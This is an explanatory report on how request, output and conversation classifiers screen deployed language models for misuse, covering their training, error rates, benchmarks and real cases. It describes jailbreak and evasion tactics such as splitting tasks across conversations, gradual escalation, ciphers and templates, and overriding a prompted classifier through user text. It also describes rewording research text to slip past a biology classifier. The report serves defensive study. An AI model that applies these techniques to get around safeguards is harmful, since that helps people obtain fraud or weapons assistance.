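# Request, output and conversation classifiers as layers of protection against AI misuse

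## What the three kinds of classifier see and what they are meant to stop

A misuse classifier is a program that scores text for signs that someone is using an AI model to do harm. It runs alongside the model but does not help write the answer. Companies that serve large language models run these classifiers on live traffic to block help with cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and other uses that their policies forbid.

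A *request classifier*, or input classifier, checks what the user sends before the model answers. An *output classifier* checks the model's answer, without the request, before or while the company releases it. A *conversation classifier* bases its result on many turns of one conversation. Later checks have more text to work with but can prevent less harm, and many design choices in such a system involve this tradeoff.

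### One message through a deployed model

When a user sends a message, the provider's servers assemble everything the model will read: the new message, the earlier turns, the system prompt (standing instructions from the company or from the developer who built the product), and often files or search results. The request classifier then checks some or all of this text, depending on the product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the checks cover everything the model reads, so a web page or an uploaded file can trigger them even when the user typed nothing suspicious.

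A flag on a request is easy to act on because the model has produced nothing yet. The company can refuse the request, pass it to a less capable model, or steer the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of a user who seems to be generating spam, where the company adds instructions to the system prompt and lets the model reply. However, the classifier has to judge the request before there is an answer to check, and many requests have both a harmless answer and a harmful one.

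The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An output classifier can wait for the whole answer, which lets the company withhold all of it but keeps the user waiting. A *streaming check* instead scores the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming check that predicts after every token whether the full answer will turn out harmful, and gives that prediction as a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does its first screening with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes to produce each token).

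Text that has reached the user's screen can't be taken back. According to Microsoft's documentation, its content filter returns an error for a flagged prompt, while a flagged answer ends with a special finish reason and may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard any partial output after a stop. This helps well-meaning developers keep incomplete answers out of their products, but it doesn't stop a user who wanted the partial output from keeping it.

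The model rereads the conversation on each turn, and so does the classifier if it has access to the history. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that developers who continue after a stop without removing or rephrasing the offending turn will get further refusals. A conversation classifier also scores the turns as they accumulate. At best it withholds the next piece of a plan, because the user already has the earlier pieces.

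*Cross-conversation monitoring* is automated review that links separate conversations, sessions or accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for misuse that shows only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. Much of this review happens after the misuse has occurred, when a warning or a ban can only prevent the user's next attempt.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop and calls tools, such as an email account or a web browser, and it can do damage before it writes any final answer. Microsoft therefore offers checks at four points for agents on its Foundry platform: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the output. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated run in which an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message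 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data out at message 68. The paper counts a flag at message 25 as a success. It treats a flag at message 1 as far too early, because it would disrupt the agent's work before the agent had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 as far too late. The value of a flag therefore depends on when it arrives, which a count of caught and missed cases does not show.

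### Classifiers and trained refusals

Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests, and a trained refusal is an answer that the model writes. A classifier is separate software that can stop the model whether or not the model would have refused. Anthropic's API, the interface through which developers send requests, returns a trained refusal as ordinary text but marks a streaming classifier's stop with a dedicated stop reason. A count of those stop reasons therefore leaves out trained refusals.

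Developers use both request and output classifiers because of *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get it to give help its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak is *universal* if it works on most forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to break their system in a red-teaming programme, then tested a random sample of the prompts on several set-ups. A model with no safety training gave substantially harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. The rate was about 14% with safety training, 2% with a request classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well.

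The ranking of the set-ups is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps between them. The attackers had been working against a system with classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that the starting figure of 16% is low because the attackers reworded the questions until they were no longer asking for much. In a separate test, the researchers used synthetic jailbreak attempts, after discarding those that failed even on a model without safety training. Trained refusals alone stopped 14% of these attempts, and the system with classifiers stopped over 95%.

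Trained refusals have improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of attempts in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, and OpenAI backs it up with system-level classifiers and offline detection. Because the model refuses many attempts itself, testers can learn little about a classifier from the whole system's success rate unless they also run the model without the classifier.

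### Counting the errors

A classifier usually produces a score, and the *threshold* is the score above which the result counts as a flag. As an invented example, suppose a request classifier with a fixed threshold processes 100,000 requests, 200 of them harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 499 | 659 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 99,301 | 99,341 |
| All | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

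*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags (160 of 200, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags (499 of 99,800, or 0.5%). The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic that it flags (659 of 100,000, or about 0.66%). About three in four flags are on harmless requests, despite the low false positive rate, because harmful requests are so rare.

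A lower threshold would catch some of the 40 missed requests but also flag more harmless ones. Recall therefore means little without the false positive rate. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. Cunningham and colleagues, who were building for production, set the thresholds of their stand-alone classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of user conversations. In the table above, a 10% false positive rate would mean flagging 9,980 harmless requests, and a 0.1% rate would mean flagging about 100. Recall measured at the higher rate does not apply at the lower one.

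Companies know the exact flag rate of their live traffic, but they can only estimate the other two rates because nobody has labelled every request as harmful or harmless. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system on a month of real traffic, defined as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, gives the figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries. With traffic this clean the two rates must be close, so the error matters little here, but it would matter on a product that attracts more abuse. A low flag rate is also no evidence of high recall, since a classifier that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero.

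The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, then about 9.5% of harmless conversations with twenty requests will contain at least one false flag (1 − 0.995²⁰). Real errors cluster, because a user who asks about toxicology once tends to ask again, so the true share is probably lower, with more false flags for each affected user.

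The choice of threshold determines who is inconvenienced. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to their attackers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, a rate no company could accept. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the launch settings of Claude Fable 5 as deliberately conservative, with priority given to robustness. The names of threshold settings can also mislead. In Microsoft's documentation, the "Low" setting flags everything from low severity upwards, which should make it the strictest, but the same table calls it the least restrictive.

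### One fraud campaign in five versions

Suppose a user wants a model's help with an email campaign that impersonates a bank to defraud its customers. Which classifier could detect the attempt depends on how the user goes about it.

*Laundering* means making a forbidden request or answer look harmless by disguising it, splitting it or presenting it as a routine task such as translation. In *splitting*, a form of laundering that much of the literature calls decomposition, the user divides a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. *Escalation* means moving towards a forbidden goal in small steps, so that no single turn stands out.

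| Version | What the user does | Where the evidence of harm lies |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Asks for the campaign outright | In the request |
| Disguised request | Presents the work as a routine task | In the answer |
| Disguised answer | Has the model reply in terms whose real meaning only the request gives away | In the request and the answer together |
| Escalation | Starts with ordinary bank correspondence and shifts it turn by turn | In the sequence of turns |
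| Split | Asks for the parts in separate conversations | In the set of conversations |

An openly harmful request is easy to stop. A request classifier can block it before the model writes anything, and a well-trained model would probably refuse it anyway.

An output classifier has the advantage with the disguised request, because the email has to work as a fraud whatever the user called it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a mild example with the same structure, in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. But a bank's security team may want imitation fraud emails to train its staff, and the answer it needs could match the criminal's line for line. No classifier can separate the two from the answer alone. Pairs like this cause some of the false positives in any such system, and the remedy is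 information from outside the text. Anthropic, for instance, considers account trust signals and lets organisations with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for looser cyber restrictions.

When an answer is disguised, the request and the answer can each pass when checked separately. An *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request and context that produced it, has a better chance of catching the disguised answer if it can detect how they are related.

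An output classifier can catch gradual escalation if the final answer contains the whole fraudulent email, even without knowing how the user got there. Escalation can evade a check that reads only the newest message, since the last request may be only a small edit to an existing draft. It can also evade an output classifier when the harmful material is spread over several answers. In both cases, a conversation classifier can compare the latest message with earlier turns, and it may detect the escalation before the user gets the harmful material.

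Pramod and colleagues formally define splitting as breaking a harmful intent $h$ into requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that together are enough to accomplish $h$, although no single $q_i$ is. In their test data, all the parts are in one conversation, so a monitor can in principle piece together the intent. The version in the table is harder to detect because the parts are spread across conversations. Even a perfect conversation classifier would correctly pass each one, because none contains enough to do harm. Detecting this version requires monitoring across conversations, and the user may have collected all the parts before the monitoring links them.

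Attackers use these approaches, and one person can combine several. In a survey by Sharma and colleagues, participants reported gradual escalation over many turns, encodings and other disguises, and splitting, as well as role-play and various template attacks.

### From comment filters to context

Classifiers for harmful text are older than chat assistants. Perspective API scores comments for attributes such as toxicity and threat, as BlueDot Impact's introduction to the subject explains, and OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure also offered moderation services. Inan and colleagues, at Meta, found these tools a poor fit for guarding a language model. None distinguished the risk in a user's request from the risk in the model's response, each enforced one fixed policy, developers could not retrain them, and all ran on small models. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023 for anyone to download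 and adapt, treated checking prompts and checking responses as separate tasks. One model did both, with different wording in its instructions for each, and Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to make this distinction. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers followed in January 2025, pairing a request classifier with a streaming output classifier and training both on examples generated from a written policy. Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, although one participant found one in a separate one-week challenge, as BlueDot Impact recounts.

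In 2026 the emphasis moved to context. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found attacks that got past the separate checks by linking the request and the answer, and they replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) counts Llama Guard and the Qwen team's Qwen3Guard among several deployed systems that now read conversation context instead of isolated turns. The original Llama Guard already accepted conversations of several turns, but its makers had built the training data from opening prompts and fresh responses to them, and discarded the rest of each conversation. By September OpenAI was reporting work on safeguards that handle context across conversations. Reading more text has not solved the problem of timing. In October Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. On splitting attacks, all of them were poor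 at raising their first flag after the agent's first harmful step but before it completed the goal, even those that separated harmful runs from harmless ones well.

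## Writing the policy and training the classifiers

Before anyone can train a classifier, someone has to decide which texts count as harmful. The three kinds of classifier need different labels. Request labels depend on what the user is seeking, output labels on how much help the answer gives, and conversation labels on where the conversation is heading.

### One exchange with three labels

Suppose the user planning the bank fraud works gradually. They first ask which customers are least likely to check who sent an email, then have the model draft an ordinary service notice from the bank. In their latest message, they ask for a more urgent tone and a line telling readers to confirm their details today, and the model makes the edit.

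| Layer | Question for the labeller | Text the labeller reads | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | What is the user seeking? | The latest message, asking for a more urgent notice | Harmless |
| Answer | How much would this text help someone do harm? | A finished notice in the bank's name, asking customers to confirm their details | Borderline |
| Conversation | Where are these turns heading? | A question about which customers are easiest to fool, then the notice, then the edit | Harmful |

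Bank staff often ask for edits like this, so the request on its own is harmless. The notice would work as a fraud, but a real bank might send something similar, so a labeller who sees only the answer can't tell whether it is fraudulent. Only the opening question makes the purpose clear.

Messages and conversations should be labeled separately. If every message is given the conversation's label, a request classifier would learn that asking for a more urgent tone is a sign of fraud, and it would flag the bank's own staff. Labeling a conversation by its worst single message would mark many escalating conversations as harmless. A conversation label should also record the turn from which a reviewer would want the system to act. Otherwise, training rewards a classifier for flagging the first turn of every conversation that later went wrong.

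Most classifiers are trained on two labels, so borderline answers have no label of their own. The policy owner has to decide whether an answer like this notice counts as harmful.

In the instructions that Sharma and colleagues published for their chemical-weapons work, the wording changes between layers. Their request classifier looks for text that provides or requests dangerous information, while the instructions for a comparable output classifier mention only providing it. The request classifier should also flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, because an output classifier can't assess text that it can't decode. The output classifier should flag any answer written in such a cipher or language, whatever the content. These rules may also flag someone who is inventing a language for a novel.

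### Training from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are named after the "constitution" that Sharma and colleagues start from, a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and forbidden. The forbidden list in their chemical-weapons version covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The much longer allowed list includes harmless chemistry, such as explaining common medications, any other harmless topic, such as gardening advice, and harms unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams. Under this policy, the classifier should therefore label even an open request for the bank fraud as allowed, and another classifier has to catch it.

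The researchers then generate the training data with a helpful-only model, which is trained to be useful but not to refuse. This model writes requests across all the categories in the constitution, along with both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model filters out any refusals, because a refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

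The researchers then vary the examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and combining several of these changes. Each variation keeps the original's meaning and label, which pushes the classifier to respond to content rather than form. More kinds of variation, more training data and larger classifier models generally made the classifiers more robust.

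Harmless training examples help a classifier catch attacks. In the researchers' tests, adding harmless data generated from the allowed list to a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text improved robustness by more than 40%. This is because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry can keep false positives down only by raising the threshold, and then more attacks score below it.

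These examples have to be close to the line between allowed and forbidden content, but clearly on one side of it. For their first prototype, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks, which is called automated red teaming. They dropped this data from the next system because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy. A feedback loop seems to have worked better. In preliminary experiments, they found topics that one version of the classifier wrongly refused, added those topics to the allowed list and trained again.

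The last step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on the new examples. The researchers got the best results from a base model, one that had not had any safety training. They suspect that safety-trained models have already learned a different idea of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, and that this makes it harder for them to learn a narrower policy.

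The request classifier reads the input inside a template that describes the task, and completes a sentence stating whether the dialogue was harmful. The output classifier gives its score after every token instead. For an answer with tokens $t_{1:T}$ and label $y$ (1 if the full answer is harmful), training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

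The sum penalises the classifier at each position $T'$ for predicting the wrong label from the text so far. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text and helps prevent overfitting. Early in training, $p$ is the score at the current token. It gradually changes into the highest score so far, because in live use a single score above the threshold ends the answer. Both classifiers were more accurate when they gave their verdict by completing a sentence than when they scored each token, but the researchers still used per-token scores for the output classifier because they made streaming simpler.

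### The 2025 results

The synthetic jailbreak attempts that Sharma and colleagues used were disguised versions of ten questions about chemical weapons, and some of the disguises had been kept out of the training data. The classifiers cut the attempts' success rate from 86% to under 5%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased compute use by 23.7%.

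These figures come from a later version than the prototype that the human attackers faced, and the researchers tested this version only with automated attacks. The 0.38 percentage points are an increase over the model's existing refusal rate, although later work sometimes quotes them as the total rate. The increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

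The average also doesn't show which users get refused. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26%, compared with 1.5% on the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Among ordinary users' conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

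The researchers estimated the extra computation the classifiers required from live traffic in which the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. Because both classifiers used the same size of model, nearly all of the extra computation went to reading the input, so the largest savings would come from reducing that part.

Both the flag rate and the computing power needed have since fallen. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 system had a flag rate of 0.05% and took about 3.5% of the computing power that the earlier design used.

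### Fine-tuned, prompted or probed

Three common ways to build a classifier are to fine-tune a language model, to give a general model the policy in its prompt and ask it for a verdict, and to train a probe on the protected model's activations.

| | Fine-tuned language model | General model with a written policy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the policy gets in | Through labelled examples | Through the prompt | Through labelled examples |
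| What a policy change takes | New data and retraining | Editing the text | New data and retraining |
| Running cost | Moderate | High, especially if the model reasons first | Close to zero |
| Who can build one | Anyone with enough examples | Anyone who can write a policy | Only someone with access to the model's activations |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models built for the prompted approach. The developer supplies a policy and a user message, an answer or a full chat, and the model reasons about the policy before classifying the content. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI recommends the prompted approach where the harm is new and the policy keeps changing, where examples are scarce, or where a good explanation matters more than speed. The company uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner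 to launch products under strict policies and then loosen those policies as it learns more, without retraining a classifier each time. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

In their *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI and ROOST, an organisation that works on open safety tools, recommend that a policy for such a model have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few short examples of each. They advise against words like "usually" and, based on early testing, suggest a length of 400 to 600 tokens. For the bank fraud, the criteria might forbid messages that falsely claim to be from a company to obtain customers' login details, but allow explanations of how to recognise such messages. The examples would have to include the hard case, a security team's training email, and state clearly whether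 it violates the policy.

Accuracy drops a little with each policy added to the prompt. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the two models, the larger one got every label right on 46.3% of test items when it had to apply several policies at once. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%. One wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong, so accuracy on each policy is higher than these figures. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, but with five policies and independent errors, 46% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each.

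OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues found the same when they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier, either with 32 worked examples or with step-by-step reasoning. Their fine-tuned classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks, refused less harmless traffic and cost less to run. Sharma and colleagues were testing their own company's method, partly on attacks the company had created, but OpenAI reached the same conclusion despite having good reason to prefer the opposite.

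An attacker can also write text that tries to override a prompted classifier's policy, because the policy goes into the system message and the content under review goes into the user message. OpenAI tested how well its models follow a system message when a user message contradicts it. On one of these tests, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model followed the system message 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model it was built from. OpenAI's report treats this as less important because end users aren't supposed to chat with these models, but a classifier reads what end users write, which gives them much the same opportunity. The test used chat tasks rather than classification, so it doesn't directly measure the risk, but anyone who deploys such a model should check for it.

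Probes, by contrast, add almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues trained one that nearly matched a fine-tuned classifier on recorded jailbreaks, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A probe works on one model's activations, so a provider would probably have to train a new one for each model it protects.

Teams can also combine these approaches. A team without data can start with a written policy, improve its wording where the model and human reviewers disagree, and train a cheaper classifier once it has enough reliable labels. In fields such as biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner.

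### Specialised products and general models

Many developers buy or download a classifier instead of building one. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested whether these specialised products are better than simply asking a general model. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The disguises include simple encodings, fictional framings and attacks refined by another language model. The general models received a few lines of instructions to answer with a 0 or a 1.

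The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to recall on disguised harmful prompts, a quarter to recall on plain ones, and half to avoiding false positives on plain harmless prompts. A classifier that flags either everything or nothing scores 0.5.

| System | Recall, plain | Recall, disguised | False positive rate | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
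| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's own table appears to have the headings of the two recall columns swapped. Its separate results for plain prompts match the column headed "adversarial", so the columns are the other way round here.)

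All six general models scored higher than all five specialised products. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard missed almost every harmful question asked openly. Some products had learned to recognise jailbreak templates themselves. The team's blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that these products flagged any question inside such a template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

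The result is narrower than the title suggests. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks, so their failure on plain questions mostly shows that nobody should use them as the only request classifier. NeMo, the best of the "specialised" products, was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, and its score was within the margin of error of Mistral Large's. GPT-4 helped label the data, which may have given it a small advantage. The benchmark covers only single requests, so its results don't apply to output or conversation classifiers.

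One of its side findings supports having a separate classifier. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to judge prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgement did not match its behaviour on about 30% of prompts, counting both harmful prompts it answered and harmless ones it refused. For Mistral Large, the mismatch was more than half. A second call to the same model, asking only for a judgement, can therefore catch harmful requests that the model would have answered.

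Newer results only partly match the earlier ones. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems, this time on answers as well as requests. One of the three researchers had worked on the original benchmark, so this isn't a fully independent check. On undisguised harmful requests, the specialised model Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% with no false positives, and the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the results on answers were similarly close. Specialised systems were typically about five times faster. The products had changed since 2025. Qwen3Guard is a fine-tuned language model, much closer to the Constitutional Classifiers than to the pattern detectors that did badly in the first test.

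General models kept their lead on jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% at a false positive rate of 15.9%, whereas Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. These false positive rates depend on how the prompts are labelled. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless question in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, but a company might want to flag the wrapper itself, as Sharma and colleagues did with ciphers. Under that policy, many of Lakera Guard's errors would count as correct. Two specialised detectors beat every general model on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, but the general models were told to look for harm, not injections.

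Waibl and colleagues also found a problem with training or testing on synthetic data. In their first run, a small Mistral model scored a suspiciously high 97% on a test whose synthetic examples had been written by another Mistral model. After a model from outside the test reworded those examples, the small model's score dropped to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. The small model had apparently picked up on the other Mistral model's style. A classifier trained on one model's writing could also come to rely on that model's style and do worse on text that people write.

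The near-perfect false positive rates do not carry over to live traffic either. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content and used 300 harmless prompts for each test. Zero errors in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, ten times the limit of 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues set. A team that needs a rate that low has to measure it on thousands of harmless requests from its own users.

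## Screening the request before the model answers

A request classifier gets the first chance to stop misuse, but it has to guess what the answer would contain.

### What the classifier reads and when it runs

Developers of a request classifier must choose how much of the model's input to give it. The latest message alone is quick to check, but a message like "make it sound more urgent" means little without the draft it refers to. The system prompt shows what kind of product the user is using, which lets the classifier treat a question about overdoses differently in a tool for nurses than in a general chatbot. Files and retrieved web pages can also contain harmful material.

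An agent keeps reading new text from its tools after the opening request, so a single check at the start would miss that text. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Its automated checks scanned the user's messages, the external tool calls and the final output on every turn.

Long inputs are a problem for small classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two downloadable request classifiers from Astroware AI, both trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens. Inputs in the Claude traffic that Sharma and colleagues measured averaged about 19,300 tokens. If a developer cuts a long input to fit, the classifier may never receive the harmful part.

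HaloGuard can instead split a long input into overlapping windows and check each one, flagging the whole input if any window is flagged. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance 2,048 tokens at a time, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes instead of one. The extra passes add delay, so the developers recommend this mainly for monitoring that runs alongside the product, not for checks the user has to wait for.

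More windows also mean more chances of a false flag. If each harmless window had a 4% chance of a false flag, and the errors were independent, an input with four windows would have about a 15% chance of at least one (1 − 0.96⁴). Overlapping windows share text, so the real figure would be lower. The developers also claim that the method catches harmful requests spread across a long input, but it can do this only when enough of the request falls inside one window, because the classifier never compares one window with another.

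Normally, the model starts generating only after the classifier has checked the request. HaloGuard sits between the user and the model, and the application decides what to do with a flagged request: block it, ask the user to clarify, pass it to a larger classifier, or log it for review. A provider could also start the model at the same time as the classifier and hold back the answer until the check finishes. The user would wait less, but the provider would spend compute on answers it discards, and an agent would have to hold back its tool calls as well as its text.

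### What early screening gains

Blocking a harmful request before the model answers leaves the user with no partial answer, and it stops an agent before it acts on the request, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

Blocking a request also saves the provider the cost of generating an answer. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, the classifier flagged about 0.66%, so blocking those would save roughly that share of the generation cost. But the classifier would have to read every request, and on ordinary chat traffic the saving probably won't cover the cost of running the classifier. The saving could be larger where a single request starts an agent on hours of work.

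A request can also contain information that the answer leaves out, such as who the user works for and why they want help. These details can make the request look more or less suspicious, sometimes wrongly.

### The chikungunya grant application

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which the company's biological safety classifier blocked a user's request for Claude's help with a research funding application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research genetically alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The proposed work targeted the virus's ability to spread and evade the immune system.

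The wording alone did not show whether this was misuse. Scientists routinely write funding applications, and Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments. The same research could also make the virus more dangerous, and a vaccine developer and a weapons programme might describe the laboratory work in much the same way. The affiliation added to the concern, because the researchers seemed from the application to be civilians but were to do the work at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though its classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

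The investigation found facts that no classifier could have detected from the request. Anthropic linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform hid where its traffic came from. Its developer had also built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, so the researchers could still get an answer if Anthropic blocked them.

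Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit written work from the same chikungunya research. The text now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new description is why the classifier didn't block the work. Still, this kind of rewording could get past any check that relies on how users describe their work.

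Anthropic's report describes a second grant application that, unlike the first, the classifiers did not block. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete proposal for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic attributes the classifiers' decision to the dual-use nature of the research and its explicit focus on weakening the virus. Yet the company also says that knowing which genes help these viruses evade the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. The two projects had different stated aims, but such aims are weak evidence of what a laboratory will do with the results.

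Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that it also needs information about accounts and institutions. Someone must still decide which research to help. In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called this an uncomfortable position for AI companies, because they are making value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight.

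### Guessing at an answer that doesn't exist

A dual-use question can have both a safe, general answer and a harmful, detailed one, but a request classifier that can only pass or block the question has to treat them the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made a related argument about training, saying that a yes-or-no judgement of the user's intent works poorly for biology and cybersecurity. It trained the model to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. If a classifier blocks the question first, the user never gets that answer.

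The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use biology prompts without OpenAI's other safeguards, compared with 91.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A request classifier that blocked every prompt in this test would have prevented unsafe responses to 8.9% of them with the older model, but only 3.0% with the newer one. It would also have blocked every useful answer among the safe responses, though some of those responses were presumably refusals. As models get better at answering safely, a broad request classifier therefore prevents less harm for each good answer it blocks. Some companies still accept this tradeoff, as Anthropic did when it restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions on Claude Fable 5.

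Request classifiers also miss some harmful requests. A request may contain parts that look harmless and become harmful only when the model puts them together or works out what they refer to. To catch such a request, the classifier would have to do the same, and it is usually much smaller than the model. Training on known disguises helps to some extent. HaloGuard's training data includes common encodings and requests broken into pieces, but its developers wanted the classifier to recognise common disguises, not to decode arbitrary ones. A classifier that also reads the answer can detect the harm more easily, because by then the model has put the parts together.

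In other cases, even a request classifier that reads everything the model reads has no good reason to flag a request, because the text contains nothing suspicious. Anthropic discovered a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked to more than 4,700 of these personas, and the apps presented the service as fully human. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

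### HaloGuard and the line between similar requests

HaloGuard's developers designed their training data to reduce wrongful blocks. Like Sharma and colleagues, they began with written rules and generated examples from them. Their rules cover 46 broad areas, divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they also wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, they might pair a request for help committing arson with a question about how investigators determine the cause of a fire. These pairs are meant to stop the classifier from treating a word like "accelerant" as proof of harm.

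Of the roughly 1.26 million prompts in HaloGuard's data, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but borderline, and 17% are everyday requests. The developers added the same disguises, such as role-play and encodings, to harmful and harmless prompts alike so that the classifier would not treat a disguise as a sign of harm. Sharma and colleagues did the opposite with ciphers, flagging any attempt to use one. HaloGuard's approach should wrongly flag fewer people who use unusual formats, but it leaves the classifier with little evidence for judging a message it can't decode.

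For an early version of the classifier, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so it learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts together, and the final data covers 46 languages.

HaloGuard gives a safe or unsafe verdict, the main policy category, a confidence score for that category, and any other categories that apply. Each label has its own threshold. A developer could block a high-confidence case of cyber abuse automatically but send a doubtful request for medical or legal advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. The category also helps with later corrections, since a team can see whether most of its false positives were flagged as, say, fraud or weapons.

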